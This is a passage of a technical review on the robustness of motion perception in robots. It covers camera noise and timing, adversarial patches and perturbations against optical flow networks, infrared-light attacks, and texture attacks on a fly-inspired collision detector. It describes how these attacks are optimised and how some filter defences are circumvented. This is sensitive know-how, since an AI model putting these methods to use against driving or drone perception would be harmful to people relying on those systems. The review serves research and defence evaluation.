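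If amplification made up for the whole 11.5-fold drop and the noise came mainly from the random arrival of photons, the noise would grow by a factor of √11.5, or about 3.4. A standard deviation of 3 grey levels per frame would become about 10, and the difference between two frames would have a standard deviation of about 14. The typical edge from the start of the report, which changes a pixel by 10 levels, would be hard to see without averaging.

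The adjustment itself could also look like motion. Suppose the lights go out during a task, and the camera restores the brightness over 30 frames, multiplying the light signal by 1.085 each time. After the usual encoding of brightness (a gamma of 2.2), a still pixel that ends at 160 would start near 53. It would change by about 2 levels per frame at first and by about 6 at the end. A stationary wall would therefore produce a frame difference for a full second, and by the end that difference would be more than half as large as the edge's. Cowling compared two fairly steady light levels, so the experiment did not capture such a transition.

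### Repeated frames and the timing of rows

Low light can also reduce a camera's frame rate, because an exposure may need more than a thirtieth of a second. Both webcams had a setting switched on that allows this. The time stamps in the recordings were nominal, so Cowling looked for slowdowns by counting frames that repeated the previous one while the scene was moving.

| Camera | Training recordings | Normal light | Low light |
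|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 14.5% | 10.4% | 12.8% |
| Wrist | 7.7% | 7.5% | 9.4% |

Halving the frame rate would have produced about 50% repeated frames, so the cameras had not slowed down much. But repeats were common even in good light.

A repeated frame gives a policy that uses single images a picture that is a thirtieth of a second old, but an agent that uses only differences between frames would measure no motion. If an object moves 4 pixels per frame and the camera delivers one frame twice, the measured motion is 4, then 0, then 8 pixels. At the front camera's rate in low light, this would happen nearly four times a second. A controller that averages over several frames would still get the right speed, but one that reacts to each measurement would respond to an apparent stop followed by a jump. With accurate capture times, the software could skip the copy and divide the next displacement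 by the correct interval, whereas evenly spaced nominal times would hide the fault.

A steady but lower frame rate can make image corruption shift the estimated flow more per frame but less per second. Yi and colleagues found that JPEG compression shifted RAFT's output by 3.1 pixels at 10 frames a second and by 1.3 pixels at 30. To estimate speed, a robot has to multiply by the frame rate, so the shift becomes 31 pixels a second at the slower rate and 39 at the faster one. For snow, the figures are 55 and 110. Each speed estimate would therefore have been steadier with the slower camera, although a robot with the faster one gets three estimates in the same time, can average them and can react sooner.

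Timing also varies within a frame. Most low-cost cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of an image one after another. If a camera takes 20 milliseconds to read 480 rows and the image moves sideways at 300 pixels a second, a vertical post appears to lean by 6 pixels from top to bottom. Under steady motion this does little harm to a motion signal, because the post leans equally in the next frame and each row is still compared with the same row recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier.

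Vibration breaks that regularity. If a drone's motors shake the image up and down by 1 pixel, 100 times a second, the camera goes through two cycles of vibration while it reads one frame. Different rows then shift by different amounts between frames, by up to 1.7 pixels in either direction, and parts of the image appear to stretch or shrink. A system that detects looming could mistake the stretching for an approaching object. With a camera that records all rows at once, the whole image would shift together.

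Lamps can cause a similar problem even when nothing moves. Many lamps on a 50 Hz mains supply flicker 100 times a second, so with short exposures the same camera would record light and dark bands. At 30 frames a second, the bands would jump by 80 rows from one frame to the next. Cameras suppress them by matching the exposure time to the mains frequency. Cowling's front camera was set for 60 Hz in a building with a 50 Hz supply. Cowling did not test flicker. It advises against correcting such a setting after recording the training data, because the policy would then receive images unlike those it learned from.

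## Adversarial patches and lights against optical flow networks

This section covers patches and lights designed to mislead particular networks, unlike the rain and snow of the previous section. In 2019, Ranjan and colleagues published the first adversarial attacks on optical flow networks. Later groups corrected their explanation of why the attacks worked and tested defences that others had proposed. Nearly all of this work measures errors in estimated motion on recorded or filmed scenes, with no robot or car acting on the estimates.

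### One patch for every frame

Ranjan and colleagues wanted a patch that would work on images the attacker had never seen. They therefore optimised it over many pairs of frames, at random positions and with small changes of size and angle. The patch p minimises

E[ (f · f̃) / (|f| |f̃|) ]

where f is the flow vector that the network estimates without the patch and f̃ is the vector it estimates with the patch. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 when they point the same way and −1 when the patch has reversed the estimated motion. Since f is the network's own estimate and not the true flow, the researchers could use about 32,000 unlabelled driving frames instead of the 200 with measured flow. The cosine ignores the length of the vectors, so the optimisation did not directly seek the largest end-point error.

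The attacks targeted two kinds of network. The encoder-decoder networks FlowNetC and FlowNet2 condense the images into coarse features, then expand them into a flow field. The spatial-pyramid networks SpyNet, PWC-Net and Back2Future first estimate motion on a coarse version of the images, then correct it at finer levels. The table gives the end-point error in pixels on KITTI driving scenes, with a separate patch for each network and patch size.

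| Network | No patch | 0.1% of image | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 | 29.07 | 40.27 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.90 | 17.04 | 24.42 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.00 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.50 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.24 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

The largest patch multiplied FlowNetC's error by more than six and FlowNet2's by five, but barely affected the pyramid networks. The more robust networks were not necessarily more accurate. SpyNet, a pyramid network, was less accurate without any patch than FlowNet2 was with the smallest one.

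The researchers then optimised a single patch against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on all five networks and two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow, which estimate flow without a neural network. FlowNetC's error rose to 86.12 pixels and FlowNet2's to 36.13. No other method's error changed by more than 0.2 pixels. Nearly all the damage lay outside the patch, since FlowNetC's error was still 80.69 pixels with the patch area excluded.

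The attack they call black-box is weak evidence that patches transfer to unfamiliar networks, because FlowNet2 is a stack of smaller networks that includes a FlowNetC. Optimising a patch against FlowNet2 in effect also optimised it against FlowNetC's design.

They also filmed a printed copy of the patch. It disturbed FlowNetC's output whether or not the camera moved, and the disturbance vanished when a person covered the patch. This shows that the patch still has an effect when filmed with a real camera, but they did not measure the error.

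To find the cause, Ranjan and colleagues gave the networks two identical frames of random noise with the patch on both, so the true flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the patch's influence spread across the whole image in the encoder, and the decoder amplified it. PWC-Net estimated large false motions at its coarse levels with or without the patch, then corrected them at the finer levels. They concluded that ideas from classical methods, such as image pyramids, make networks more robust.

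### The correlation layer

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, rejected this explanation. They first found that Ranjan and colleagues had mistakenly scaled the input images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how the networks' developers had scaled them in training. The table compares the two scalings, with errors in pixels and each patch at its most damaging position.

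| Network | Scaling | No patch | 2.1% of image | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | As in the 2019 study | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC | As in training | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
| FlowNet2 | As in the 2019 study | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2 | As in training | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

With the correct scaling, FlowNetC still failed badly, but most of FlowNet2's apparent weakness disappeared. Schrodi and colleagues also found that the larger patch raised the error of FlowNetS, a plain encoder-decoder, only from 14.33 to 17.92 pixels, so the encoder-decoder design could not be the cause of the vulnerability. FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which the related FlowNetS lacks.

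A correlation layer searches for matching content in the two frames. The encoder first describes the surroundings of each position x by a list of numbers, g₁(x) in the first frame and g₂(x) in the second. The layer then computes a score for many candidate displacements d:

c(x, d) = g₁(x) · g₂(x + d)

One high score among low ones marks the likely displacement, and later layers turn the scores into flow.

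Schrodi and colleagues tested whether the damage passes through this layer. They pasted a harmless patch of random noise into the frames and recorded the network's internal features. They then put an adversarial patch in the same place and replaced the attacked features with the recorded ones, at a single point in the network each time.

| Features overwritten in FlowNetC | End-point error |
|---|---|
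| None | 25.95 |
| Input to the correlation layer | 11.31 |
| Output of the correlation layer | 12.67 |
| Branch that bypasses the correlation layer | 28.36 |

The error without any patch was 11.50 pixels, so a clean output from the correlation layer removed nearly all the damage. Cleaning the branch that bypasses it did not help. This is better evidence than a comparison between different networks, because everything else in FlowNetC stayed the same.

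Schrodi and colleagues also moved the patch across each image in steps of 25 pixels and recorded the error at each position. The error depended heavily on the image and the position. Even PWC-Net and RAFT, which are much more robust on the whole, could produce large errors, especially where the patch lay on a region of fast motion. Schrodi and colleagues therefore report both the median and the worst position, though they consider the worst position hard to exploit physically.

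### Repeated patterns in a small window

PWC-Net and RAFT have correlation layers too, so the layer alone does not explain the failure. Schrodi and colleagues attribute it to the repeating patterns in the optimised patches and to the aperture problem. On a patch of stripes, even movement across the stripes is ambiguous, because a shift by one stripe spacing reproduces the same picture. The correlation layer then produces many equally high scores instead of one peak, and later layers spread this ambiguity to the area around the patch.

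The severity of this problem depends on the size of the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one feature. Before the correlation layer, it measures 31 by 31 pixels in FlowNetC, 106 by 106 in RAFT and 631 by 631 in PWC-Net. A round patch 102 pixels across covers 2.1% of the image. By simple geometry, FlowNetC's window lies entirely within such a patch at about a third of the positions on it. The windows of RAFT and PWC-Net are wider than the patch, so they always include some of its surroundings, which can show which possible match is correct.

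If repetition is the cause, an attacker should not need to optimise the patch. Schrodi and colleagues drew a striped patch by hand. At the worst position, it raised FlowNetC's error to 46.12 pixels, close to the 52.66 for an optimised patch of the same size. On FlowNet2, the stripes caused a larger error than the optimised patch (21.63 against 12.40), so the optimised results understate the worst case for that network. At the median position, RAFT's average error fell slightly, from 5.86 to 5.49 pixels. The true flow on the patch is zero, and RAFT estimated it correctly there.

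The remedy is to enlarge the window. Robust FlowNetC does this with more convolution layers and smaller filters before the correlation layer, which widen its receptive field to 103 pixels. The researchers also trained it with RAFT's procedure. Its error was 9.95 pixels without a patch and only 13.08 with the stripes at the worst position. Across variants, error under attack generally fell as the window grew. Spacing out the points that each filter samples also widens the window, but the most extreme version raised the error without a patch to 18.81 pixels.

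The reverse experiment on RAFT complicates the explanation. RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder had a worst-case error of 10.50 pixels under the striped patch, compared with 8.69 for ordinary RAFT. RAFT also has a second encoder that extracts context from the first frame alone. Removing only the context encoder gave an error of 10.09 pixels, and making both changes gave 19.12. A small window therefore did limited harm by itself, and the context encoder seems to provide some protection too.

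### Perturbations across the whole image

A wide receptive field helps a network resolve ambiguous local patterns, but it does not protect the network when the attacker can alter every pixel. Schrodi and colleagues limited the change at each pixel to 2% of the brightness range, about five grey levels, and optimised it separately for each pair of frames. They could steer PWC-Net, RAFT and Robust FlowNetC towards any flow field they chose, including the flow of a different street scene and a field in the shape of the number 42. On a sample of ten image pairs, the networks' output was closer to the attacker's target than to the true flow.

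This white-box attack also requires access to the frames. A single perturbation designed to work on every image had little effect under the same limit of five grey levels, except on some frames with dark, uniform areas or large egomotion. Only much stronger perturbations did serious harm. The researchers conclude that flow networks are robust as long as attackers cannot access the image stream.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the optimisation method, I-FGSM, takes only a small number of fixed steps in the direction of the gradient's sign. Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that its developers built it for speed, and that stopping after a set number of steps weakens the attack. Their method, PCFA, optimises for longer and penalises perturbations only when they exceed the size limit. It found more damaging perturbations than the earlier attacks.

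They measured robustness by how far the attack shifted the network's own output, as RobustSpring later did for weather and noise. They ranked networks by accuracy and robustness and found the most accurate methods particularly vulnerable. This is consistent with RAFT doing well against patches, because a patch has to exploit a local weakness, while a perturbation of the whole image can alter the evidence for motion at every point.

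*Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, 2022) describes an attack that changes the flow of chosen objects and includes a term in the objective to keep the rest of the field consistent. This makes it harder to notice than an attack that scrambles the entire field. The attack worked in white-box and black-box settings and affected later tasks that use the flow. Driver assistance systems often estimate the time to a collision from optical flow, so a car could receive a plausible flow field in which only the vehicle ahead has the wrong motion.

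Training on attacked images makes optical flow networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned networks on perturbations computed during training. Training against changes of half a grey level raised RAFT's error on clean images only from 5.47 to 5.96 pixels, but did not protect it well against changes of five grey levels. Training against the larger changes did protect it, but raised the clean error to 10.15 pixels. They describe "little negative effect" on performance, which is hard to reconcile with the near doubling of the clean error.

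### Two filters that removed too much

Another approach is to find the patch and remove it before the flow network runs. Muzammal Naseer and colleagues developed Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) for image classifiers, and Adithya Anand and colleagues developed Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) for systems that recognise actions in video. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested how both affect optical flow.

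Adversarial patches tend to have strong local contrast, and both filters search for it. LGS computes the slope of the brightness at each pixel and scales the results so that the steepest slope in the image equals 1. It marks blocks of 16 by 16 pixels in which the slopes add up to more than a threshold, then darkens the marked blocks:

I′ = I × (1 − min(1, 15 G))

G is the scaled slope, so a pixel in a marked block turns black if its slope exceeds about a fifteenth of the steepest in the image. ILP uses second derivatives, which measure how abruptly the slope changes. It checks each marked pixel again and paints over those with values above about a thirtieth of the maximum, using surrounding colours.

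These thresholds are low, and ordinary street scenes are full of sharp edges. Flow networks use those edges to estimate motion, so a filter that removes steep slopes also discards much of the evidence of motion. The table gives the end-point error on unattacked KITTI frames.

| Network | No defence | LGS | ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 13.13 | 12.77 |
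| SpyNet | 24.03 | 25.15 | 24.74 |
| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.61 | 14.52 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 |

Both filters made every network less accurate, and the errors of the three best networks more than doubled. These three had probably been trained on KITTI, since RAFT's error of 0.63 pixels is about a ninth of what Schrodi and colleagues measured for a version not trained on it.

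Both filters contain hard thresholds that give an attacker's optimiser no useful gradient, so the defence can look strong merely because the optimiser is stuck. Scheurer and colleagues replaced these thresholds with smooth approximations when computing gradients. They also favoured patches whose pixel values change gradually, which the filters would be less likely to detect. The table shows how far, in pixels, each attack shifted the flow outside the patch. Defence-aware patches, unlike ordinary ones, were optimised with the defence taken into account.

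| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS, ordinary | LGS, defence-aware | ILP, ordinary | ILP, defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 1.78 | 2.97 | 3.27 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
| SpyNet | 1.48 | 3.97 | 4.05 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.56 | 1.31 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
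| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

On FlowNetC, both filters, ILP and LGS, seemed to solve the problem until the attacker adapted to them. ILP then lost most of its benefit, while LGS kept some. Schrodi and colleagues' change to the architecture worked much better than either filter, without any preprocessing of the input.

For every other network, the filters increased the shift even under the ordinary patch. Scheurer and colleagues found that the defence-aware patches against the best networks were full of fine, high-contrast noise, the opposite of what would evade detection. They suspected that these patches worked by attracting the filter. Both filters judge contrast relative to the rest of the image, so a patch with extreme contrast can concentrate the filtering on itself and leave the real scene intact. To test this, they used a hand-drawn checkerboard, which shifted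 RAFT's output by only 0.19 pixels without a defence, but by 1.45 pixels with LGS and 1.53 with ILP.

In this situation, the attack can improve the flow. In one street scene, LGS ruined RAFT's estimate for a car in the unattacked image, and adding the patch restored it. The measure counts this improvement as a loss of robustness because it records any change in the output. The paper's claim that the filters harm robustness therefore depends partly on its definition of robustness.

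The results still count against using the filters. RAFT's clean error was 0.63 pixels and its shift under attack was 0.33, so undefended RAFT's error outside the patch was at most about 0.96 pixels under attack. With either filter, its error was at least 1.36 pixels even without an attack. The same calculation supports leaving GMA and FlowFormer undefended. The limit is approximate because the two measurements cover slightly different pixels.

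Scheurer and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report the defended system's accuracy on clean images, attack it with the defence in place, and test the flow component separately from the system around it. A test of the complete action recognition system had made both filters look useful. Their results cover only filters that detect and remove patches, and leave open whether more specialised defences could work.

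### Newer networks

The three patch studies tested networks from 2022 or earlier, and none included GMFlow, which steered the forest-flying drone described earlier. Their error figures are best treated as results for older networks, but the mechanism behind FlowNetC's failure would apply to any network that matches features from small windows.

In *FlowBench*, a much broader study, Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) evaluated 57 trained models on three datasets, with nine adversarial attacks and 23 common corruptions. They consistently found that the methods leading the standard accuracy benchmarks were unreliable and generalised poorly. This agrees with Schmalfuss and colleagues' 2022 ranking but differs from the results for patches alone, where the accurate networks RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer were the most stable. In a more recent benchmark, Yi and colleagues include SEA-RAFT, a descendant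 of RAFT, but test it only on corruptions.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) includes optical flow among its test tasks. Its attack perturbs only the first of the two frames and takes ten gradient steps to maximise the end-point error. This is a narrower threat than an attack that can alter both frames to worsen the mismatch between them. Given the experience with LGS and ILP, any such defence should be judged by its error when the attacker optimises through the defence itself.

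### Infrared lights on a moving plate

All these attacks add a pattern to the image. In July 2026, You and colleagues reported a physical attack that instead changes an object's brightness from one frame to the next. They mounted infrared lights on a plastic plate moving along a track and filmed it with an infrared-sensitive camera. People cannot see this light, but it changes the plate's brightness in the recording, which violates brightness constancy.

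They attacked RAFT and PWC-Net in a dark enclosure with adjustable lighting. The plate moved at 6 to 33 centimetres a second, 30 to 120 centimetres from the camera. They did not use the networks' gradients, but they searched for effective light settings using the networks' output in the same physical set-up. An attacker would therefore need access to the target network, or a similar one, while preparing the attack.

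The effect is hard to express in pixels because You and colleagues did not measure end-point error. Their main score appears to be the average brightness of the picture in which they drew the flow. White means no motion, so a score of 1 would be a blank picture. RAFT refines its estimate in repeated passes, and with 12 passes the score was 0.820 without the attack and 0.919 with it. The amount of colour in the picture thus fell by a little more than half, and the plate's motion became much less visible but did not disappear. The drop was similar for every setting from 10 to 15 passes.

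Their second score is less informative. They say a high value indicates chaotic flow, but the formula, one minus the average local variance, gives its highest value for a perfectly smooth field.

The attack worked best in moderate light. Bright surroundings overpowered the infrared lights, and in near darkness the networks could hardly track the plate even without the attack. Distance made little difference. RAFT's score fell from 0.929 at the slowest speed to 0.838 at the fastest, and You and colleagues infer that the attack is more effective on slow objects. But the speed test has no figures for an unattacked plate. A faster plate could produce a more colourful flow picture even without the lights, so the lower score need not mean that the attack was weaker.

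They did not compare their optimised settings with lights that flickered at random, so the benefit of the optimisation is unclear. Removing any one part of their objective lowered RAFT's score only slightly. The largest drop, from 0.900 to 0.869, came from removing the part that rewards large brightness changes between frames.

RAFT performed well with one darkened frame in the exposure tests by Yi and colleagues. It may do worse here because several lights on a small surface change the surface's pattern as well as its overall brightness.

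The paper presents the attack as a threat to surveillance and autonomous driving, but the experiment with a plate on a track differed greatly from both. The plate had none of the shape or texture of a car, the background was still, and no tracker or vehicle acted on the flow. The attack also requires a camera that records infrared. You and colleagues say that cameras made for low light usually lack an infrared filter. Adding one would block the attack before it reached the sensor, but would also prevent such cameras from using infrared illumination at night. Combining the flow with another motion signal, such as the difference between frames, might help without that drawback. The attack's lights change between frames, which makes this difference large across the plate, so the plate would stand out in a difference image even though it fades from RAFT's output.

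## Collision detection in a model of the fly's visual system

A machine can detect an approaching obstacle from the growth of its image, without computing optical flow. An object of width w at distance Z fills an angle θ = 2 arctan(w / 2Z) of the view. At a distance of 4 m, an obstacle 50 cm wide approaching at 2 m/s fills 7 degrees, and its image grows by 3.6 degrees a second. At 1 m it fills 28 degrees, and its image grows by 54 degrees a second. Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives the time left before the collision, about 2 seconds in the first case and 0.5 seconds in the second, without using the object's size or distance.

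### Locust neurons on small robots

Locusts have neurons called lobula giant movement detectors, which fire most strongly when something approaches. In *Towards Computational Models and Applications of Insect Visual Systems for Motion Perception*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trace many artificial versions back to a network that Rind and Bramwell proposed in the 1990s, and describe later versions used on wheeled robots, cars and drones. In the original design, a pixel that changes brightness excites its own cell and, slightly later, inhibits the neighbouring cells. The edges of a looming object move fast enough to stay ahead of this inhibition, which suppresses the response to slow edges.

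*Collision Selective Visual Neural Network Inspired by LGMD2 Neurons in Juvenile Locusts* (Fu, Hu and Yue, 2018) models a neuron that responds only to dark objects approaching against a bright background, such as a bird against the sky. The model first computes the difference between successive frames and adds a fading remainder of earlier differences. It then separates increases in brightness from decreases and almost completely blocks the increases.

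The researchers ran the detector on Colias, a robot 4 cm across with a camera that records 72 by 99 pixel images at 30 frames per second. In a closed-loop test, the robot drove around an arena about 110 cm square with 10 to 20 obstacles and turned away whenever the detector fired. The paper shows the robot's paths in four layouts but gives no collision rate. The researchers also switched off the motors and rolled balls of five shades towards the camera. In bright surroundings, the detector recognised four balls and missed the white one. Against a dark background, it missed all five because each was lighter than the background.

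To avoid false alarms when the whole view changes, the detector also suppresses its output if the average pixel changes by more than ten grey levels. In a test with a turning camera, the output stayed suppressed until the turn ended. An attacker should therefore be able to silence the detector as an obstacle approaches by flashing a lamp that changes the whole image by more than ten levels. Fu and colleagues did not test this.

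Collision detection is harder for such detectors on drones, which tilt and accelerate abruptly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing LGMD's Looming Selectivity for UAV with Spatial-temporal Distributed Presynaptic Connections*, ran an earlier locust model on video from a drone flying towards a chair. It raised false alarms while the drone pitched forward and gathered speed, well before the chair was close. Their version favours edges that cross the image at the high speeds typical of looming. When the whole view changes, it raises its threshold instead of switching off. They report that it distinguished looming from background motion considerably better, though none of these tests involved an adversary.

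### A network wired like a fly

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues introduced a network that follows the connectome of the fruit fly's visual system, a map of its neurons and synapses. Unlike the robot detectors, this network is differentiable, so an attacker can use its gradients. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026), Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues call the network FlyNet and attack it on a collision-detection task.

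FlyNet has 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections. The voltage h_i of neuron i changes according to

τ_i dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j w_ij f(h_j) + h_i^rest + l_i

Here w_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j, f sets negative voltages to zero, h_i^rest is the resting voltage, and l_i is the incoming light, which reaches only the photoreceptors. A neuron with a larger time constant τ_i responds more slowly and averages its input over a longer period. The connectome fixes which neurons connect, with how many synapses, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. Training on optical flow from the animated film Sintel set only 734 numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength for each pair of connected types.

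The model's input is coarse, with one brightness value for each of 721 hexagonal columns. Each column has four types of T4 cell, which respond to moving bright edges, and four types of T5 cell, which respond to moving dark edges. Within each group, each type responds to one direction: up, down, left or right. Together, the cells give 8 × 721 = 5,768 motion signals.

No trained copy of FlyNet had the correct preferences in all eight cell types, so Garcia-Duran and colleagues report results for a hybrid. They took the copy with the best flow estimates and replaced the parameters of one faulty T4 type with those from the second-best copy.

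### Hiding a collision in an object's texture

In the task, a sphere or cube, rendered at 100 frames a second, flies towards a camera for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. On a "hit" it heads straight for the camera. On a "miss" it crosses the line of sight and ends up a short distance beyond it. The object is black or white, or has a chequered, wavy or random pattern. Its apparent size grows from about 5 degrees to as much as 110 degrees, at up to 1,420 degrees a second. Biologists use similar stimuli to make flies escape.

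The researchers froze FlyNet and trained a small network, the decoder, to turn the 5,768 motion signals into a probability that the object will hit. They trained it on about 600,000 moments from 6,000 flights. The decoder receives only the signals at one moment, so any memory of earlier frames has to come from FlyNet. The decoder stands in for LPLC2, a type of fly neuron that combines T4 and T5 signals and helps trigger escape. A second decoder estimates the object's position and velocity.

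The attack changes the object's surface and leaves the rest of the scene alone. Because the renderer is differentiable, the researchers could calculate how each of the 128 × 128 points on the texture X affects the final decision. Starting from a texture X₀, they minimised

loss = (error relative to the answer "miss") + 0.02 ‖X − X₀‖

on flights that were hits. The second term penalises large changes to the texture. The pattern moves and grows with the object, as paint would, whereas a perturbation added to each frame could change arbitrarily over time. This is a white-box attack on rendered input, and its effect is a wrong decision. No robot acts on the result.

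The attack made FlyNet's accuracy collapse, while random noise on the same surface had hardly any effect. In this comparison, the strongest attacks could change a point on the texture from nearly black to nearly white, which amounted to repainting the object.

### The Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator

To find out why the textures work, Garcia-Duran and colleagues turned to a classic model of insect motion vision, the Hassenstein-Reichardt correlator. It compares two neighbouring inputs after delaying one of them. Let i be an input near the centre of the view and j its outer neighbour. C is the brightness at an input minus the average over the whole view. For a delay τ, the correlation is

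g(τ) = ⟨ C_i(t−τ) C_j(t) − C_j(t−τ) C_i(t) ⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over time and over all such pairs. A positive g indicates expansion and a negative g contraction.

Suppose a bright spot with C = +1 reaches the inner input first and the outer input one delay later, and each input is otherwise zero. The table gives the value at the moment of comparison, before averaging.

| What happens | C_i(t−τ) C_j(t) | C_j(t−τ) C_i(t) | Result |
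|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot moves outward | (+1)(+1) = +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Bright spot moves inward | 0 | (+1)(+1) = +1 | −1 |
| Bright spot moves outward and turns dark on the way | (+1)(−1) = −1 | 0 | −1 |

The correlator gives the same output for a spot that moves outward while its contrast inverts as for one that moves inward. This is the reverse-phi illusion, which also affects people. It depends on a violation of brightness constancy.

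Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, showed the illusion to fruit flies walking on a floating ball. Striped patterns moved around the flies in 4-degree steps, and their contrast flipped at each step. At low speeds the flies turned against the motion, but at high speeds they could turn with it, depending on the width of the stripes. Silencing the T4 and T5 cells showed that the illusion depended on them.

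That result is slightly puzzling, because T4 handles brightening and T5 handles darkening. If the two pathways were fully separate, a bright spot that turned dark would move from one pathway to the other, and neither would compute the negative product. Leonhardt and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a model in which 10% of the unfiltered brightness leaks into both pathways. The weakness therefore comes from imperfect separation as well as from multiplication.

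### What causes the missed collisions

Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested FlyNet on a version of reverse-phi by inverting the contrast of the approaching object at regular intervals. The predicted probability of a hit dropped sharply at each inversion and then recovered. With an inversion every 0.33 seconds, errors in the decoded position and velocity rose at the same moments, and the decoded velocity tended to change sign. More frequent inversions left the network too little time to recover. These failures occurred with textures from the training set, so disrupting FlyNet does not require an unfamiliar surface.

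The optimised textures were unfamiliar, which alone might have caused the decoder's errors. To test this, the researchers started from a texture that hid the collision and searched for the closest texture that revealed it again. The restored texture was just as far from the training textures as the starting one, yet the predicted probability of a hit recovered and the position and velocity estimates improved. This is good evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause, but the researchers measured unfamiliarity as distance between pixel values. Two textures equally far from the training set in pixels can still produce motion signals that differ in how unusual they are.

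The correlation g closely followed the motion errors throughout. When the deception was strongest, g was close to its value under reverse-phi. To test whether g caused the errors, the researchers optimised textures to lower g at a delay of 80 milliseconds, without using FlyNet or the decoder. The probability of a hit fell to about 0.3. When they raised g instead, the probability stayed above 0.8.

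This is the strongest step in the argument, because both optimisations altered the texture freely and only the one that reversed the motion statistic hid the collision. An attacker would need to know only that the network computes something like this correlation, and would not need its gradients. The experiment shows that a low g is enough to cause missed collisions. Testing whether a low g is also necessary would require trying to cause missed collisions while keeping g at its normal level.

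The evidence from FlyNet's internal activity is weaker. Across all T4 and T5 signals, the correlation with activity under reverse-phi was 0.834 for the original texture, 0.874 for the deceptive one and 0.864 for the restored one. On a scale where the original is 0 and reverse-phi is 1, the deceptive texture reached 0.203 and the restored texture 0.149. The differences are statistically significant. However, the restored texture shifted activity almost three-quarters as far towards reverse-phi as the deceptive one did, and the decoder still classified it correctly, so most of this overall shift does not explain the failure.

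### How a fixed pattern can reverse the correlation

In reverse-phi the object changes its brightness as it moves, whereas an optimised texture stays the same. A calculation with stripes shows one way in which a fixed pattern could still produce a negative correlation. Suppose that smooth light and dark stripes with peak contrasts of +1 and −1 move outward across the view. Let λ be the distance from one bright stripe to the next, Δ the distance between neighbouring inputs, and f the number of bright stripes that pass an input each second. Averaged over time, the formula becomes

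g(τ) = sin(2πΔ/λ) sin(2πfτ)

The first factor is positive for broad stripes. With a delay of 80 milliseconds, the second factor is positive up to 6.25 stripes a second and negative between 6.25 and 12.5. In the negative range, the stripes travel more than half their spacing during the delay, and the correlator matches a bright stripe with the dark one that follows it, so outward motion registers as inward. Stripes narrower than two input spacings can also reverse the sign, because they make the first factor negative.

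The optimised textures may exploit such effects. The exact limits would differ in FlyNet because its neurons smooth signals over time instead of delaying them by a fixed amount.

A detector could check its output by also using a shorter delay. With a delay of 40 milliseconds, the second factor in the same formula stays positive up to 12.5 stripes a second, so the two delays would give opposite signs for stripes that fool the longer one. An attacker who knew about this check could optimise a texture against both delays at once, though that might be harder on an object whose stripes speed up as it approaches.

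### Fifty copies of the same network

Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested a single hybrid copy of FlyNet, and trained copies can differ considerably. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied the 50 copies that Lappalainen and colleagues had released. Each copy has eight T4 and T5 cell types, which gives 400 preferred directions in total. Only 190 of these were within 45 degrees of the cell type's known direction in real flies.

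The copies also differed in their response to reverse-phi. Dhawan used moving stripes whose contrast flipped at every step and counted how many copies detected motion in the opposite direction. With a stripe period of 30 degrees, between 14 and 46 of the 50 did so, depending on the speed. With a period of 90 degrees, the number ranged from 1 to 37. Some copies failed to detect even ordinary motion at the slowest speeds, which makes the results at those speeds hard to interpret.

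At a period of 90 degrees and a speed of 65.7 degrees a second, all five small and all five medium-sized convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on the same task also reported the wrong direction. This can happen because inverting the contrast of a regular two-shade pattern gives the same picture as shifting it by half a period, so a backward shift can explain the new frame as well as a forward one. Sensitivity to reverse-phi is therefore not evidence that a network has a weakness that comes from the fly's wiring.

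Dhawan also ran a different white-box attack, which could alter every input value in every frame to make moving stripes appear to move the other way. In the ten copies of FlyNet tested, the smallest successful change was 21% to 27% of the stripes' contrast, at contrasts of up to one half. For a CNN with as many parameters as FlyNet and its flow decoder, it was about 13% to 14% at contrasts of one half and one quarter. Larger CNNs raised this to 15% to 25%, which removed most of FlyNet's advantage.

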